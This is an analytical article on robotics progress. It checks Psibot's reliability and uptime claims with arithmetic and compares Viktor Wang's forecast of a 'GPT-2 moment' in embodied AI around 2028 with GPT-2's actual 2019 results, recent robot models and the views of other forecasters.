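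| Success per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

Scanning a garment may take only a few steps, such as gripping it, finding the barcode, scanning it and letting go. Assembling a phone takes many more. If Psibot's 99.9% figure is the success rate for a single step, a 50-step assembly would succeed about 95% of the time, leaving about one phone in 20 to fix. If the figure is for a complete job, the individual steps must be even more reliable.

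If a robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, a 99% success rate per step rises to 99.99%, and a ten-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time. Psibot advertises this kind of recovery. But retries take time, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as a cracked screen or a parcel that has left in the wrong van.

The accuracy claim would be easy to test. About 3,000 attempts without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails no more than once in 1,000. That would take five hours at an assumed 600 items an hour. Any serious warehouse trial would produce enough data in a day, so Psibot or its customers probably already have the figures.

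The 30-day claim is more believable if it refers to the machinery. The manual gives a battery life of over eight hours and says the robot can return to its charger by itself. Thirty days is 720 hours, or about 90 battery charges, so "continuous" must allow for charging breaks or an external power supply. The manual also gives ψ-KinStream's robots an average of 3,000 hours between breakdowns. If ψ-SynRobot is equally sturdy and breakdowns happen at random, the chance of getting through 30 days without one is

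e^(−720 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 79%

Roughly four in five robots would run for a month without breaking down, but a robot that does so can still drop things every few minutes.

The rate of such mistakes largely determines how many warehouse workers the robots can replace. If each robot handles 600 items an hour and a worker needs one minute to fix each failure, one worker could look after about 100 robots at a 99.9% success rate, ten at 99% and two at 95%.

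## The forecast of a "GPT-2 moment" in two years

"We should see the GPT-2 moment in embodied AI in two years," Wang said in remarks that The Next Web published on 23 July 2026, which puts the date at about mid-2028. The article explains the phrase as the point when machines start to generalise about the physical world, as chatbots did with language. A robot would not need that generality to earn money if it could reliably do one warehouse job.

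### What GPT-2 could do in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages. It had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT, and more than ten times as much training text. To get readable text, OpenAI used pages that people had linked to on Reddit and that other users had rated well.

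Surprisingly, GPT-2 could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) got it to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") at the end, and to translate by first showing it a few translated sentences. They argued that web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of these tasks, such as an article that quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. A model has to learn something about translation to predict the next word well in such text.

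| Task | GPT-2, with no training for the task | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (word-overlap score, out of 100) | 55 | 89 for people |
| Factual questions from memory | 4.1% correct | 30% to 50% for systems that look up the answer |
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score out of 100) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summaries of news articles (word-overlap score) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |

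The first result was impressive because GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. The other results were poor, and Radford and colleagues described GPT-2's performance without task training as "far from use-able" in practice. Even for plain writing, GPT-2 usually needed several tries. OpenAI reported that about half of the samples on familiar topics were reasonable and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

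GPT-2 mattered because it showed that language models generally improved as they got larger. Radford and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on the same text, and accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage rose from 46% with 117 million parameters to 63% with 1.5 billion. The largest model still hadn't learned everything it could from the text, so a bigger one would probably do even better. These results show the effect of model size, whereas Wang's plan relies mainly on the amount of data.

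### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Other people in robotics talk about a "ChatGPT moment", which is a much stronger claim. Fortune (2026) points out that models like the one behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before its release, and that its success also came from the user experience. A ChatGPT moment therefore implies a product that huge numbers of people can use, while a GPT-2 moment needs only a research result that shows where the technology is heading.

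ChatGPT came out in late 2022, nearly four years after GPT-2. If robotics took as long, a GPT-2 moment in mid-2028 would lead to a ChatGPT moment in spring 2032. By this comparison, Wang's forecast is more modest than it sounds. The robot equivalent of GPT-2 would attempt many jobs and fail at most of them. Psibot could sell robots trained for particular jobs in the meantime, but its investors might wait a long time for a general-purpose machine.

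### Tests for the forecast

Nobody has defined a GPT-2 moment for robots, so almost any good result in 2028 could be given the name. GPT-2's own record suggests three tests:

- The model performs tasks that were absent from its training, without new robot data.
- Its results improve steadily as the data or the model grows.
- One model handles many tasks, with no separate version for each.

The most relevant system is π0.7, a VLA with about five billion parameters that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on recordings of varying quality, including failures, from many robots and from people. Each robot recording could carry labels for speed, quality and mistakes. The model can therefore learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it, because engineers can request fast, high-quality work at run time. A separate world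 model can also generate pictures of what the scene should look like after the next step, which the policy then tries to match.

π0.7 comes closest to passing the test of handling many tasks. According to the company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the one model folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes about as well as versions that the company had trained separately for each job with reinforcement learning.

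The results on unseen tasks are more mixed. π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, even though Physical Intelligence had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. The Decoder reports an 80% success rate. Experienced human operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, did about as well on their first attempts with the same arms. But π0.7's training data included a smaller robot folding shirts, so the task was new only for those arms.

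Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer was a better test. Given only that instruction, π0.7 did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence then trained the model's planning layer on those spoken instructions, so the robot could do the job by itself without any new teleoperation. The company searched its training data and found only two air fryer recordings from its own robots, plus some from a public dataset. Similarly, GPT-2 had learned its limited French from about 10 megabytes of text.

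Other 2026 systems also pass in part. NVIDIA's world action model DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress on ten tasks absent from its training, which is arguably better than GPT-2 did on most of its unseen tasks. The clearest evidence of steady gains comes from *EgoScale*, which found that robots with dexterous hands kept improving as they were trained on more hours of human video, though later studies found smaller effects.

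Psi-R2 does less well on the first test, because Psibot still records robot attempts for each new job. But Wang's forecast was for the whole field, so Psibot may not need to pass the test itself. In the agentic systems that lead NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, a language model calls existing planning tools and can attempt a new task with little or no robot training. If these systems count, the "GPT-2 moment" could arrive without a world model.

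### Who expects what, and when

Binh Pham, a robotics software engineer, thinks the moment has already come. Pham won a San Francisco hackathon in May with a voice-controlled robot that ran MolmoAct 2, an open model from Ai2. In Ai2's *MolmoAct 2 shows what open models can unlock for robotics* (2026), Pham reports that the robot did jobs the model had not trained on, and says, "I truly think it's like the GPT-2 moment of robotics." Pham is one enthusiastic user, quoted by the model's developer. MolmoAct 2 also succeeded in only about a quarter of attempts on the picking and placing tasks where Psi-R2 succeeded in 27.6%, but this doesn't disprove Pham's claim, because GPT-2's scores were low too.

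Physical Intelligence's team describes its work as the "GPT-1 moment", according to the April notes to *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026), a Y Combinator podcast with co-founder Quan Vuong. OpenAI released GPT-2 eight months after the first GPT, so at that pace robotics would reach its GPT-2 moment around the end of 2026. But OpenAI could download ten times more text, and a robotics company can't collect ten times more data that way.

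The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Abhinav Gupta, the president of the robotics company Skild, expects a "GPT moment" over the next year to year and a half. Gupta was talking about robots going into factories and warehouses, so his milestone seems closer to wide use than to Wang's "GPT-2 moment".

Wang Xingxing, the chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is more cautious. In a speech on 20 August, he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robots was two to three years away at best and five or even ten at worst, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from "ChatGPT moment"* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He defined it as the point when people can put a robot in an unfamiliar home or other setting and it handles about 80% of tasks from spoken or written instructions alone. This is far more demanding than anything GPT-2 did.

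| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binh Pham, MolmoAct 2 user | published July 2026 | GPT-2 moment | already here | Ai2 |
| Abhinav Gupta, Skild | August 2026 | "GPT moment" | by about early 2028 | The Next Web |
| Viktor Wang, Psibot | July 2026 | GPT-2 moment | about mid-2028 | The Next Web |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment | 2028 to 2036 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

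The forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest because they are about different milestones. A GPT-2 moment in 2028 and a ChatGPT moment in the early 2030s would be consistent with both Wangs' forecasts.

Three of these four people run robotics companies. University researchers seem less willing to name a year. In slides for a conference session in May, Jin (2026), of the University of Alberta, wrote that embodied AI had "not yet" reached the scale at which broad pre-training produces a GPT moment. Jin also raised the possibility that robots follow a fundamentally different scaling law from language models, in which case GPT-2's history would be a poor guide to the date.

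### Why robotics might follow language

The best argument for Wang's analogy is that robot developers can now start with a pretrained model, whereas GPT-2 was trained from scratch on 40 gigabytes of text. Video generators have been trained on footage of doors swinging and cloth falling, and vision-language models can recognise an air fryer, so developers need robot data mainly to train movement.

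Data is also getting cheaper because workers wearing a glove or a head camera can record it without a robot. The researcher Joel Jang expects someone to train a video world model on 100 million hours of first-person human video within the next few years, the same amount of data that Yao Maoqing of AgiBot thought robots might need. If results keep improving with scale, as they did for language, developers can make progress by spending more, without waiting for a new idea.

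But recordings of people don't include the actions of a robot. GPT-2's training text contained both the question and the answer, whereas Jang notes that human video contains no joint torques or gripper velocities. Even optimists in the field accept this. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, one of the company's researchers says the internet has no free supply of robot actions, so the company has to create its own.

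Physical contact is another difference. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, has researched robots for more than four decades. He says in the Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) that picking up a coffee mug is much more complex than predicting a word, because it involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup.

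A robot's mistakes also do more damage than a text generator's. A person using GPT-2 could generate ten paragraphs, keep the best and delete the others, while a robot might break nine mugs before it lifted one successfully. A model as unreliable as GPT-2 would therefore be much less useful in a robot than on a screen, and developers would find it harder to release such a model and learn from the results.

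### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), of the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. By contrast, the largest reported set of teleoperated robot data was about one year long. At that rate of collection, Goldberg writes, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

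The essay doesn't spell out the conversion, but a rough one gives a similar answer. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each worth about three quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute without stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes ≈ 86,000 years

Psibot's target of one million hours comes to

1,000,000 ÷ (24 × 365) ≈ 114 years

of continuous recording, or about a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. If Psibot added a million hours every year, it would need almost 900 years to catch up. If its total grew tenfold every year, it would pass Goldberg's figure three years after reaching the first million. The date therefore depends far more on how fast collection grows than on the size of the gap today, and nobody expects collection to stay at one year of data per year.

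Goldberg also compares robots with much later models than GPT-2. At about six bytes per word, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contain 6.7 billion words, or about 51 years (447,000 hours) of nonstop reading. By that measure, a million hours of data would be more than twice GPT-2's total, and Generalist's half a million hours already slightly exceed it. The data gap is therefore a much weaker objection to a GPT-2 moment in 2028 than to a ChatGPT moment, against which it is a strong one.

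Both comparisons treat an hour of reading as equal to an hour of handwork, which is doubtful. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, compared with about 15,000 words in an hour of reading, but most of the images are nearly identical to the one before. Text is also far more varied. GPT-2's eight million web pages covered almost every subject, while Psibot has recorded 4,821 tasks for an average of 20 hours each. And Goldberg was counting robot data, which includes the robot's own movements. Psibot had 5,417 hours of that in April, or a little over seven months. There is no agreed way to adjust for these differences, so although the calculation can show that data is scarce, it can't predict when a breakthrough will happen.

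Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually, but proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to work now and can collect data on the job. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's taxis and Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines, which have gathered 22 years of data in four years. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so has a commercial interest in this approach. Ambi's 22 years of parcel-sorting data also haven't produced a robot that can cook, which shows that more hours of data alone aren't enough.

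Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic about the data gap. On the Automated podcast, he argues that collecting real-world data by deploying robots is easier than researchers tend to think, and that other data sources work best when added to a model already trained on plenty of real-world data. Psibot's plan to start in warehouses fits both his advice and Goldberg's, but its deployments are still small, and most of its data comes from people.

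Goldberg dismisses simulation as a way to close the gap, calling it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. MolmoBot has since succeeded after training only in simulation, which weakens that claim for rigid objects, though it still stands for cloth and tight-fitting parts.

### Brooks on dexterity

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, that more data won't help if it is the wrong kind. He expects it to take more than ten years, until at least late 2035, for anyone to profitably deploy humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

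Brooks writes that end-to-end learning succeeded in speech, images and language after engineers had converted the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Language models break text into tokens. Touch has no equivalent, because people have never had a technology for recording a sensation, sending it elsewhere and playing it back.

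Human hands depend heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment the essay describes, a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips, the person took about four times as long and failed many times to pick up a match.

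The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Brooks draws. The person still lit the match, using sight and the feeling left in the rest of the hand. A robot with a poor sense of touch might likewise manage many jobs slowly. That could be acceptable in a home, but a production line with a fixed time for each step couldn't allow four times as long.

Brooks was criticising companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train robots mainly on video of people. The objection applies less to Psibot because its gloves record touch. But Psi-R2 still can't feel a grip slipping. Brooks also writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. If that is still true, Psibot can't solve the problem by collecting more data.

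The best reply came three months later, in December 2025. "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" announced that Physical Intelligence had solved a series of very difficult challenge tasks. Brooks had endorsed a "humanoid robot Olympics", a list by his colleague Benjie Holson of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. An expert who visited the company, most likely Holson, told Scientific American that its robots had no force sensing. The visitor had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require it, but enough video demonstrations made it unnecessary.

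This is good evidence that vision can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks expected. It is weaker evidence for a GPT-2 moment, because Physical Intelligence trained its model further for these tasks, and the visitor said people demonstrated each task hundreds of times by teleoperation. Brooks's forecast about profitable deployment is still unresolved. He also has an interest in the debate, because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

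### Have forecasts run early or late?

Experts were too cautious in their forecasts for language models. Brooks writes that the models' abilities went beyond anything people thought was near. But this is a poor guide to forecasts for robots, because software can improve and reach millions of users without anyone building a machine.

The evidence from robotics is mixed. Research results have arrived earlier than expected. Physical Intelligence solved a large part of Holson's challenge in about three months, and Y Combinator's podcast notes describe robots performing tasks with no specific training, when the same tasks had required hundreds of hours of data a year earlier. Practical use has been slower. In 2025, Unitree's chief, Wang Xingxing, expected the breakthrough within five years at most, but a year later he raised that limit to ten. In the same August speech, he said that Unitree's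 robots were still less efficient than people and needed retraining for every new task. Brooks reports that investors in 2025 were talking of humanoids taking over most human jobs within two years. That forecast has less than a year left and will almost certainly prove wrong.

This pattern favours Wang's forecast, since a GPT-2 moment is a research result. Robots with two-jaw grippers may have reached it in 2026, judging by GPT-2's actual scores, and another year and a half should be enough to establish whether they have. The forecast is much less certain for robots with human-like hands, Psibot's business. In a fair test in 2028, one model would attempt a few dozen unfamiliar jobs with bags, boxes and small parts, without any new robot recordings, and the testers would publish every failure.

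Wang also had a reason to choose an exciting comparison, because Psibot was raising money when the forecast appeared. TechNode reported the end of the round five weeks later. Two years is soon enough to interest investors, but they couldn't check the forecast before investing. Mentioning GPT-2 also invites people to imagine ChatGPT coming next, although Wang promised only the first. Unitree's chief executive gave the longer forecast a day after the company's shares rose 460% on their debut, when it no longer needed to persuade anyone to buy into the listing.

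Levine, whose company also depends on investors, is less specific about timing. On The Peterman Post, Levine says the speed of progress is "very hard to foresee" because roboticists are still working out the parts of the problem.
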